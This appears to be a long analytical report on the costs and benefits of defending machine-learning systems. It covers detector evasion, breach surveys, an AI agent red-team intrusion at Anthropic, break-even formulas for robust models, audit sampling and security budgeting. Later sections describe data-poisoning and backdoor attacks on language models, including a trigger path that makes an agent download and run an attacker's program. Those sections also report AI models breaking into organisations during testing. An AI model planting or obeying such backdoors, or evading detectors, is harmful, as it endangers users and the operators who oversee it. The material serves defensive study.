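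They prove that if a share α of the caught pages can evade detection through one change of the lowest-cost kind, then at least α of those pages have a minimal evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. This is nearly true by definition, but they also found that α was large for every detector they tried, which is more useful. With all 30 features, about 31% of pages needed only a single change costing one unit.

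Allagan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot get around this limit by choosing a different type of model, and must change the features or the cost of faking them. Their experiments support this for the four types they tested. However, none of those models had adversarial training, and α depends on the model as well as the features, so a detector trained against these particular changes might do better. The calculation also always finds the cheapest way to evade the detector, whereas a phisher who cannot see inside it may try several changes that fail.

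### What breached companies report

Phishing pages and malware have to get past detectors, but attacks on companies that use AI for other purposes often don't exploit how the model processes its inputs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Roughly one in five reported a breach involving an attack on AI models or applications. The causes often included compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud services.

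IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. This figure proves little without the rate among all organisations surveyed, because if that were also 92%, those with AI-related breaches would be no different from the rest. Only 40% of those surveyed reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not.

For every 1,000 organisations like those in the survey, these percentages give:

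| | AI-related breach | No AI-related breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI access controls | 184 | 416 | 600 |
| AI access controls | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 organisations without controls, 184 (31%) had an AI-related breach, compared with 16 (4%) of the 400 with controls. The rate was almost eight times as high among organisations without controls.

The calculation combines answers to differently worded questions, so it doesn't show that installing access controls cuts the risk by seven-eighths. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, while the 40% used access controls of any kind, and a company that has just been attacked may well decide that its controls were not proper ones. If 85% of all the organisations lacked proper controls, the rates would be 22% without them and 11% with them, a ratio of two instead of eight.

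The sample also includes only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so companies whose controls kept every attacker out are missing. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026 and exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records each, so the very largest breaches are missing too. Companies that control access to their AI probably take more care in other ways, and some companies without controls may have little AI to attack. IBM also sells security products, and its account of the survey advertises several of them.

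Even so, an association this strong is some reason to check access controls early, because they are cheap and familiar. The survey does not compare them with model robustness, and its cost figures are a reason not to dismiss attacks on models altogether. The most expensive AI incidents involved model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. A few very costly cases could produce such averages, but some companies evidently believe that attackers have used these methods on them.

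Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reads the "one in five" result differently, as the share of affected companies where attackers got in through a connected program, an application or a misconfigured cloud service. If that is right, the familiar causes account for a smaller part of AI-related breaches than IBM's summary suggests. The calculation above follows IBM's own wording.

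An intrusion at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows the ordinary route in more detail. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel management. Cathedral reported reaching salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

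Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that Cathedral could not access customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described, because Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

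In either version, a more robust Claude would have made no difference. Better supplier management, narrower permissions for suppliers' products and faster monitoring could all have limited what Cathedral reached.

Cathedral was running a test, but criminals use the same kind of route. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that attackers had breached the cloud company Vercel through an outside AI tool that an employee used. Earlier that month, a North Korean group was reported to have inserted malicious code into Axios, a library that many websites rely on.

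### Attacks that nobody notices

All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. An intruder who steals salary data may leave traces in a log, but a successful evasion leaves a record of an input that the model judged harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They call for forensic methods that could recognise computed attacks.

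Companies miss much cruder attacks than these. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three had not detected the activity. These were ordinary break-ins that did not involve fooling a model. A company that overlooks a break-in is unlikely to notice when a model misjudges one image among millions.

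Later papers have added less evidence than their number suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers models that detect intruders in network traffic, also reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one, but it relies on an earlier paper by Apruzzese and others for this point. It adds that such attacks are unlikely because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it, and because making simple changes blindly is easier.

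A company can estimate how often it is attacked by having people review a random sample of inputs, including those that the model passed with confidence. If reviewers find no attacks among n inputs, the company can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean inputs put the limit at 1%, and 3,000 put it at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a mail service that handles a million messages a day could be receiving up to 1,000 attacks a day. The method also depends on reviewers being able to recognise an attack, which is easier with a fake bank page than with a slightly altered photograph.

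### Attackers who change route

If companies block easier methods of attack, attackers may target the companies' models instead, as Raff and colleagues expect. Whether they do depends on how much they would gain.

Suppose a fraudster can get $3,000 out of an insurer by stealing a password for $200, bribing an employee for $2,000, or computing a way to evade the claims model for $5,000. Only the first two are profitable. If the insurer improves its password security, the fraudster will turn to bribery. If it prevents bribery too, no profitable route is left. Making the model more robust would not prevent any of this fraud, because evading it already costs more than the fraud brings in.

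If the fraud brings in $10,000, the computed attack is also profitable, and the fraudster can turn to it once the other two routes are closed. The insurer then has good reason to want a robust model, although a second check on large claims might prevent the same fraud for less money. In general, robustness to computed attacks saves money only when such an attack is the cheapest route left and costs less than it brings in.

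In most known cases so far, attackers who changed route moved from one ordinary weakness to another. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Most large companies have many suppliers, so an attacker may have many such weaknesses to try before the model becomes the best target.

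Attackers have much fewer easy alternatives to attacking the model when the model is itself the barrier. A spam filter, an antivirus product or an identity check exists to stop people who want to get past it, and fraudsters already attack such models. The argument that attackers have easier routes also applies poorly to prompt injection, because an attack on a language model can be a single sentence of plain English, which takes almost no effort to write. Researchers scanning the web have found such sentences planted in live pages.

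### When AI lowers the price

Most of the evidence about attackers' habits dates from a time when a computed attack took scarce expertise. A language model that can do the expert's work would make such attacks easier. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could, without human help, break published defences against evasion. One agent broke 75% of simplified, textbook-style defences but only 13% of the real ones, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so current agents would probably do better.

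AI is also making ordinary attacks cheaper. Attackers used AI in one in four of the breaches in IBM's survey, up 56% on the previous year's report, according to Security Management. Their uses included deepfake impersonation and malware. The table above covers a separate category, attacks on AI systems. Joos puts the average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI at $6.04 million, against $5.03 million for those in which they did not.

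AI has also become good at finding flaws in conventional software. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models found weaknesses in highly secure government computers. In April 2026 the security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer that models anyone can download were about six months from matching the leading ones at finding bugs (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). He expected that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit bugs.

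A company's choice of defence depends on how far each price falls. If AI halves the cost of all three routes in the insurance example, the fraudster still prefers the stolen password. But the computed attack now costs $2,500, less than the $3,000 the fraud brings in, so an insurer that has closed the other two routes is no longer safe. If AI instead cuts only the cost of the computed attack, to $150, the fraudster will choose it even while the passwords are weak.

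Nobody has published prices that would show which of these is happening. Cathedral's agents spent their 12 hours on business software, and the attackers in IBM's survey used AI mostly to deceive people and write malware, so ordinary attacks still seem to be the cheapest. A company that has left its model undefended because it estimated that attacks would be too expensive should redo the estimate with current AI agents, preferably by having them attack its own system.

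## Calculating when a more robust model is worth its cost

Suppose an online retailer uses a model to judge refund claims from photographs of damaged goods. The model judges 95% of honest claims correctly, and each mistake costs about $1 in staff time. A few claimants are fraudsters who alter their photographs, and each one who succeeds costs the retailer $100. A more robust model would stop many fraudsters but misjudge more of the honest claims.

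Raff and colleagues published a way to calculate whether a more robust model is worth its cost, first as a preprint in 2023 and then in revised form in 2025. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on how often a company is attacked and what a successful attack costs it, and few companies know these numbers.

### The break-even point

The calculation uses five quantities:

- A, the ordinary model's accuracy
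- p, the attack rate
- z, the accuracy lost by making the model robust
- c_n, the cost of an ordinary error
- c_a, the cost of an error caused by an attacker

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as that model makes mistakes anyway. The expected loss per prediction is then

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

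robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

In each line, the first term is the loss from errors on honest inputs and the second is the loss from attacks. The two totals are equal when

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is what robustness saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra errors on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest drop in accuracy worth accepting:

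z* = p·c_a·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p).

This formula includes a z beside c_n that equation 2 in the paper omits by mistake. Equation 3, which adds the cost of training, has a minus sign where a plus belongs. That error may be why Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, which would follow from the equation with the minus sign. The corrected equation implies the opposite, because attackers have more right answers to overturn when the ordinary model is accurate.

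With A = 0.95, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy is:

| Attack rate | Attacked error costs the same as an ordinary one | Attacked error costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.94 points |

If both kinds of error cost the same and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models come that close to their ordinary counterparts. When Bunzel compares robust models with ordinary models of similar as well as identical design, the average loss of accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. At the retailer's cost ratio, all of these average losses would be acceptable if 1% of inputs were attacks, but none would be if only 0.01% were.

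Raff and colleagues base their advice against robust models partly on the equal-cost case, but they also say equal costs are unrealistic. When a lender approves the wrong loan by an honest mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court may order repayment. A fraudster, however, may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate. The costs of the two errors can then differ by orders of magnitude, and a robust model may be worth having.

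### Adding the cost of training

A robust model also costs more to train. If the extra cost is D and the company makes N predictions before it has to train the model again, the robust model is worth buying when

D/N < p·c_a·A − z(c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p).

For the retailer, with a 1% attack rate and a 5-point loss of accuracy, the right side is $0.85 per claim. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. If ordinary training costs $10,000, robust training at 100 times that cost adds $990,000, which the retailer recovers after about 1.2 million claims.

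That multiple is much higher than the standard method's ninefold increase per training step, perhaps because it includes larger models and extra data. At nine times the ordinary cost, the premium is only $80,000, which the retailer recovers after about 94,000 claims.

The attack rate matters more than either estimate. At 0.1%, the saving falls to 4 cents per claim, so recovering the premium takes about 2 million claims at the lower training cost and 25 million at the higher one. At 0.01%, the robust model loses money on every claim, so it never recovers the premium. A retailer that retrains every quarter has to recover the premium each quarter.

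### Imperfect robustness and conventional controls

Raff and colleagues recommend conventional controls as a way to lower p, but their equations do not include a control or allow a larger share of attacks to beat the robust model. The following extension, which is not theirs, adds both.

Let s be the share of attacks that succeed against the model, and let r be the share that a control removes before they reach it. The expected loss per prediction becomes

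c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p·s(1 − r).

For the ordinary model, z is 0 and s is 1. Without a control, r is 0. Suppose that 30% of attacks still beat the retailer's robust model, which is 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Suppose also that the retailer could require a courier to inspect the damaged goods, and that this would remove 90% of attacks. At a 1% attack rate, the loss per claim before purchase costs is:

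| Defence | Errors on honest claims | Successful attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| Robust model | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| Control | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Both | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.13 |

The control alone does better than the robust model alone if

r > 1 − s − z·c_n(1 − p) / (c_a·p),

which is about 65% in this example. A weaker control, such as a cap on claims per account that stops only half the fraud, would lose to the robust model.

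The saving from a robust model depends heavily on the retailer's existing defences. It is 65 cents per claim if there are none, but only 2 cents if couriers already inspect the goods. At the higher training cost, the retailer would recover the premium after 1.5 million claims without inspections, or 48 million with them. If inspections removed more than about 93% of attacks, adding the robust model would increase the total loss.

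Even the 2 cents may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the robust model stops the same share of attacks whether or not a control has screened them. Fraudsters who can fool a courier may be more skilled than the rest, so the model may stop a smaller share of their attacks. The retailer is better off with the control alone unless the robust model stops about half the attacks that the control misses.

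Controls also inconvenience honest customers, which the table leaves out. If waiting for a courier costs the retailer an average of 25 cents per claim in lost goodwill, the control has no advantage over the robust model. The courier's fee is an additional cost.

### Values from the benchmarks

The robust model in this example is better than most. The table repeats the calculation with Bunzel's measured averages, where s is the share of test images that a model gets wrong under attack. It keeps the retailer's cost ratio of 100, and its last column also assumes a 1% attack rate.

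| Benchmark | Average accuracy lost (z) | Average share of attacks that succeed (s) | Attack rate above which the robust model beats no defence | Share of attacks a control must remove to beat the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 7.6 points | 47% | 0.14% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on straight-line distance | 3.5 points | 24% | 0.05% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 points | 68% | 0.54% | 15% |
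| ImageNet | 8.5 points | 53% | 0.18% | 38% |

On CIFAR-100, a control that stopped just one attack in six would be a better defence than the average robust model. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the robust model would be better than no defence only when attacks made up more than 35% of inputs.

A company would choose one of the better robust models, but it could also choose the best ordinary model instead of one with the same design as the robust model. About 38% of attacks succeed against the most robust ImageNet model, which is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. A control would have to remove half of all attacks to do better than this model, and about 69% to do better than the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

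These values of s come from white-box attacks limited to small changes. Fraudsters who know little about the model would probably succeed less often with such changes, but those who can submit any photograph might succeed more often.

The value of s also depends on how much computing power attackers use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on language models by this amount instead of the number of queries. Larger models strongly deterred gradient-based attacks, which need a lot of computing, but gave little protection against ready-made prompts, which need little. Attackers could also use less computing by developing an attack on a smaller model and transferring it to a larger one. A company therefore needs an estimate of s for the kind of attacker it expects, because an average over all known attacks could be far off.

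### Estimating the attack rate with audits

Raff and colleagues advise every company that uses a model to audit a random sample of its predictions, whether or not it worries about attacks. If an audit of n predictions finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 3/n. This is because, if a share p of inputs are attacks, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, and a higher attack rate would make a clean sample even less likely. If reviewers find one attack, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

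The break-even attack rate determines how many claims the retailer needs to audit. Its robust model, with z = 5 points and s = 0.3, is worth considering only if the attack rate is above about 0.07%. An audit of 4,200 claims that found no attacks would rule out a rate that high. At $2 a review, the audit would cost $8,400, far less than training the robust model.

The retailer would need only 45 clean cases if an attacked error cost no more than an ordinary one, but 420,000 if it cost 10,000 times more. Audits are therefore a cheap way to decide against a robust model when successful attacks do little damage, but an expensive way when a single attack could be very costly.

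If reviewers recognise only half of the attacks they see, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they recognise none, the audit gives no limit. Medical researchers have the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

The length of the audit matters because attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a weakness. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models these bursts by having each attack temporarily raise the rate of further attacks. In one simulation, the rate starts at 27 attacks per unit of time, and each attack adds 9 to it before the increase fades. The long-run average rate is 67.5, two and a half times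 the starting rate.

A company that audits thousands of inputs from one quiet week could greatly underestimate its average attack rate. Spreading the same number of reviews over a year gives a better estimate. Even then, the audit covers only past attacks, and a fraud ring might start targeting the company the following week.

### Which attacks call for a robust model

Raff and colleagues apply their model to nine combinations of attack and access. They group model extraction with inversion.

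| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Inversion and extraction | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p near 0) |

A "realistic" attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against it. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent. An "impractical" attack requires so much information that it would cost the attacker too much. A "solvable" attack can be handled well enough by techniques other than a robust model, mainly differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model's outputs reveal little about any one person in the data.

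Raff and colleagues based the entries on their judgement of an average company, not on measurements. They say an attack they label impractical may be a real concern for a particular company. Cylance, whose antivirus product outsiders could reverse-engineer, was one such company.

Words like "low" are also too vague for the break-even formula. Both 1% and 0.01% could count as a low attack rate, yet they lead to opposite decisions at the retailer's costs. In the poisoning row, Raff and colleagues multiply an attack rate near zero by a large cost and conclude that the risk is near zero, which doesn't follow. If one input in a million is an attack and each attack costs $10 million, the expected cost is $10 per input, ten times the retailer's.

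Some of the low ratings also depend on what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues found no real cases of black-box poisoning, but they had excluded attacks carried out by hand. This ruled out the attack in which Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

These calculations treat p and s as fixed, but a new defence may change both. Some fraudsters will give up when their claims start to fail. If the robust model halved the retailer's attack rate, the loss per claim would fall to $0.25 instead of $0.40.

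Other fraudsters will try again. If each makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the robust model is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the loss rises to $0.76 per claim. If they can keep trying until they succeed, the robust model prevents no fraud. The retailer would lose $1.10 per claim, slightly more than with no defence, because it would still misjudge more honest customers.

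Repeated attempts weaken controls as well. Three independent attempts to get past the courier raise the loss with the control from $0.15 to $0.32. With either defence, the retailer can limit the damage by closing an account after its first fraudulent claim, provided that fraudsters cannot easily open another. Much of a robust model's value may therefore depend on a conventional control that penalises failed attempts.

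CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expects persistent attackers to exploit the trade-offs defenders make between accuracy and robustness. The retailer's robust model makes twice as many ordinary errors as the model it replaces, which gives fraudsters more errors to find and reuse.

Companies that fight spam and malware expect attackers to get past their models eventually. AI Village's *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs* recommends that they measure how long this takes and how quickly they respond. As a rough guide, suppose a model stops all attacks until someone finds a way past it, and none until the company fixes the problem. Then

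s = response time / (time to bypass + response time).

If attackers need 27 days to find a way past the model and the company needs 3 days to respond, s is 10%. If the company cuts its response time to one day, s falls below 4%. To get the same improvement from robustness alone, the company would have to make the model last 81 days instead of 27.

### Rare, very large losses

Frequent small losses and a rare disaster can have the same expected loss. Suppose a payments company handles 100,000 transactions a year, one in a million is an attack, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The expected loss from attacks is $1 per transaction, the same as the retailer's. But the retailer loses a steady amount that it can budget for, while the payments company loses nothing in most years and then $1 million about once a decade. If it has only $500,000 in reserve, one such loss could put it out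 of business.

An audit would be little help to the company. To rule out a robust model with the same z and s as the retailer's, it would need about 42 million clean transactions, which would take 420 years to process.

A more robust model would make the disaster less frequent, but no less severe. With s at 0.3, the company would lose $1 million about once in 33 years. It could instead require a person to approve any payment over $10,000. If this capped the loss from an attack at $10,000, the expected loss would fall from $1 to 1 cent per transaction, however easily attackers could fool the model. But staff would have to check large payments, and honest customers would have to wait for approval.

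### How much to spend on security in total

The break-even formula compares particular defences. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known answer to the broader question of how much a company should spend on security in total.

In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's present defences. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the company spends an extra amount x, the chance of success falls from v to S(x), and the net benefit is

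[v − S(x)]L − x.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. The total depends on how quickly S falls, and Gordon and Loeb examined two families of curves:

S(x) = v/(ax + 1)ᵇ and S(x) = v^(ax + 1),

where a and b describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. It is often much less. With L = $400,000, v = 0.5, a = 0.00001 and b = 1, the first formula gives about $41,000, or 21% of the expected $200,000 loss.

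Under the second formula, with the same L and a, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, where there is little left to gain, or above about 0.7, where the weakness is too expensive to repair. An ordinary image model under white-box attack has a v close to 1, so the company might do better to spend the money on something easier to protect.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models companies that deploy AI, also finds that spending nothing is sometimes best. It multiplies a measure of the AI's capability by a measure of the loss from a breach. If the product is 1 or less, the company should buy no AI-specific defence. Above 1, for each unit of AI it deploys, it should buy defence equal to one less than the square root of the product. A product of 4 calls for one unit of defence per unit of AI and a product of 9 calls for two, so spending should rise more slowly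 than the risk.

The 37% ceiling is a poor test for a robust model because it assumes that a company can increase its spending gradually, with no fixed costs, whereas a company can't buy part of a robust model. Suppose the retailer handles 2 million claims before it has to retrain, so that its expected loss from attacks is $2 million. The $990,000 premium is about half of that, well over the ceiling, yet the robust model would save $1.3 million and leave the retailer about $310,000 better off than with no defence. The courier inspections would save $1.8 million before costs, so they would be the better purchase if they cost less than about $1.5 million.

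The ceiling does not hold for all gradual spending either. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Under a slightly looser condition, the best amount can approach 100%. These examples start from threats that a company can eliminate for a fixed sum. If $90,000 would end a threat with an expected cost of $100,000, and spending less would leave much of the threat in place, the company should pay the $90,000.

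Gordon and Loeb also hold the probability of attack fixed and exclude catastrophic losses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) replaces the fixed probability with an attacker who weighs costs against gains. In this model, a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can move the defender's best choice from spending nothing to spending heavily, and it may be worth spending as much as the entire potential loss. For broad ranges of vulnerability, Gordon and Loeb's formula sets spending too low. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the formula to cover attackers who move to another target and defences that protect more than information.

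University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a new paper in which Gordon and Loeb, writing with Lei Zhou, still advise companies facing AI-driven attacks to spend generally no more than 37% of their expected loss. The paper also lists the difficulties of setting such a budget, including estimating the probability of a breach, the size of the loss and the productivity of the spending. A company has to know all three before it can use the formula.

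## Protecting training data and models from tampering and theft

Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical, and say most model extraction and inversion problems can be solved without a robust model. Conventional controls protect data a company has already collected and files on its own servers. They are weaker against poisoned examples that arrive with new data, and against rivals who copy a model by using it as customers would.

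### Signing training data

Suppose a clinic trains a model on photographs of skin, each of which a doctor has labelled "harmless" or "suspicious". It could protect them as follows:

1. When a doctor labels a photograph, a program computes a hash of the photograph and the label together. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different one.
2. The program signs the hash with a secret key and stores the signature with the record.
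3. It also records provenance, meaning where the photograph came from, who labelled it and when.
4. Every week, the clinic signs a list of all its records and stores a copy of the whole collection offline.
5. Before training, another program checks every signature and compares the records with the list.

If an intruder changes 500 labels from "suspicious" to "harmless", 500 signatures fail and the clinic can restore the last good copy. Signing each photograph together with its label prevents an intruder from swapping correctly signed labels between photographs. The signed list reveals deleted records, which would otherwise go unnoticed because deleting a record doesn't break any signature. Signing takes very little computation, but the clinic must guard the key, because anyone who steals it can sign false records.

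If the key is safe, an attacker has to tamper with a record before the clinic signs it. Raff and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The attacker could alter a photograph so that the doctor labels it correctly but the model still learns something false from it, or get a job as a labeller. Having several people label each photograph makes the second harder. Either way, the attacker can corrupt only new records. If a labeller turns out to be dishonest, the provenance records let the clinic remove everything that person labelled.

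Signatures don't protect against a hostile source, such as spammers who mark their own advertisements "not spam". Poison from such a source can be very hard to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer that seemed to hint at the country, but other models trained on the rest still became biased towards it. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably prevented this, even when another model rewrote every answer. A company that bought such a dataset could verify the seller's signature and still train on poisoned data. Its main protection would be to choose its sellers carefully and test the finished model.

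### Poisoning data on the web

Large image collections often consist of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the pictures themselves would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Everyone who uses such a collection therefore downloads the pictures again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that attackers could exploit these repeated downloads.

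Carlini and colleagues describe split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys a domain name that has expired since publishers compiled a list of picture addresses, and puts different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million pictures each. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of the LAION pictures, or 0.00025%, and trained a model that misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time.

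Their other attack, frontrunning, needs no purchases. Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert false text just before it reaches a particular article. The false text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale, but an attacker may need to poison only a few articles.

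Both attacks have conventional remedies. The publisher of an image collection can compute a hash of each picture when adding it to the list, and the download program can discard any picture whose hash has changed. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted them. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a day, which would protect about 90% of them from a briefly visible edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

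The hashes cause many false alarms because websites often resize or compress their pictures. One collection from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the pictures still online. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the pictures still online, there would be about 6,200 changed pictures for every malicious one, far too many for people to review. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can design pictures that pass the check.

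The publisher also has to compute the hashes when it collects the pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the attack and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

### The 250-document study

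Developers first train language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the text.

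Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. After training on 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

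This backdoor only spoils the answer, so it is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

Later studies suggest that 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) examined a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on chosen examples), that makes an agent use its tools in hidden ways. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever share of the data they made up. For the poison in *Phantom Transfer*, however, success depended on the share. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

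A more dangerous backdoor required far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in the style of manuals and forum answers, which stated that file paths containing "anthropic" require a certain command. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. They mixed these documents into the pretraining text of small models, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer.

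The backdoor survived, and in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor. But the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. In a single test with a different trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the attack's success from 20% to 1.4%. Success also rose with the size of the model, so an attacker may need less poison for the much larger models in commercial use, though nobody has tested this.

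The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the quality filters = 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most failures are on pages without comments, which the attacker could skip. On pages with comments, about 4% of comments get through, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. Placing the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take about 12.6 million comments. These numbers are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of pages, where no moderator could delete anything.

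Ordinary data processing also weakens some poisoning attacks. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. They also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. In their largest model, these comments raised preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but the effect shrank to 2.6 points after further training on clean conversations.

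### Whether poisoning is still unrealistic

Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could spend the effort better elsewhere, and that a company can go back to data from before poisoning became a public threat. This is still good advice for a company that trains a sales forecast on its own signed records.

It no longer fits developers who train on the web. Posting a few thousand comments takes little work, and a language model trained only on old text would know nothing of recent years. Filtering is difficult too, because Hu and colleagues' documents look like ordinary technical writing and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Poisoning web text therefore looks feasible, but the backdoor that needs only 250 documents gains an attacker very little, and none of these studies reports a criminal using one.

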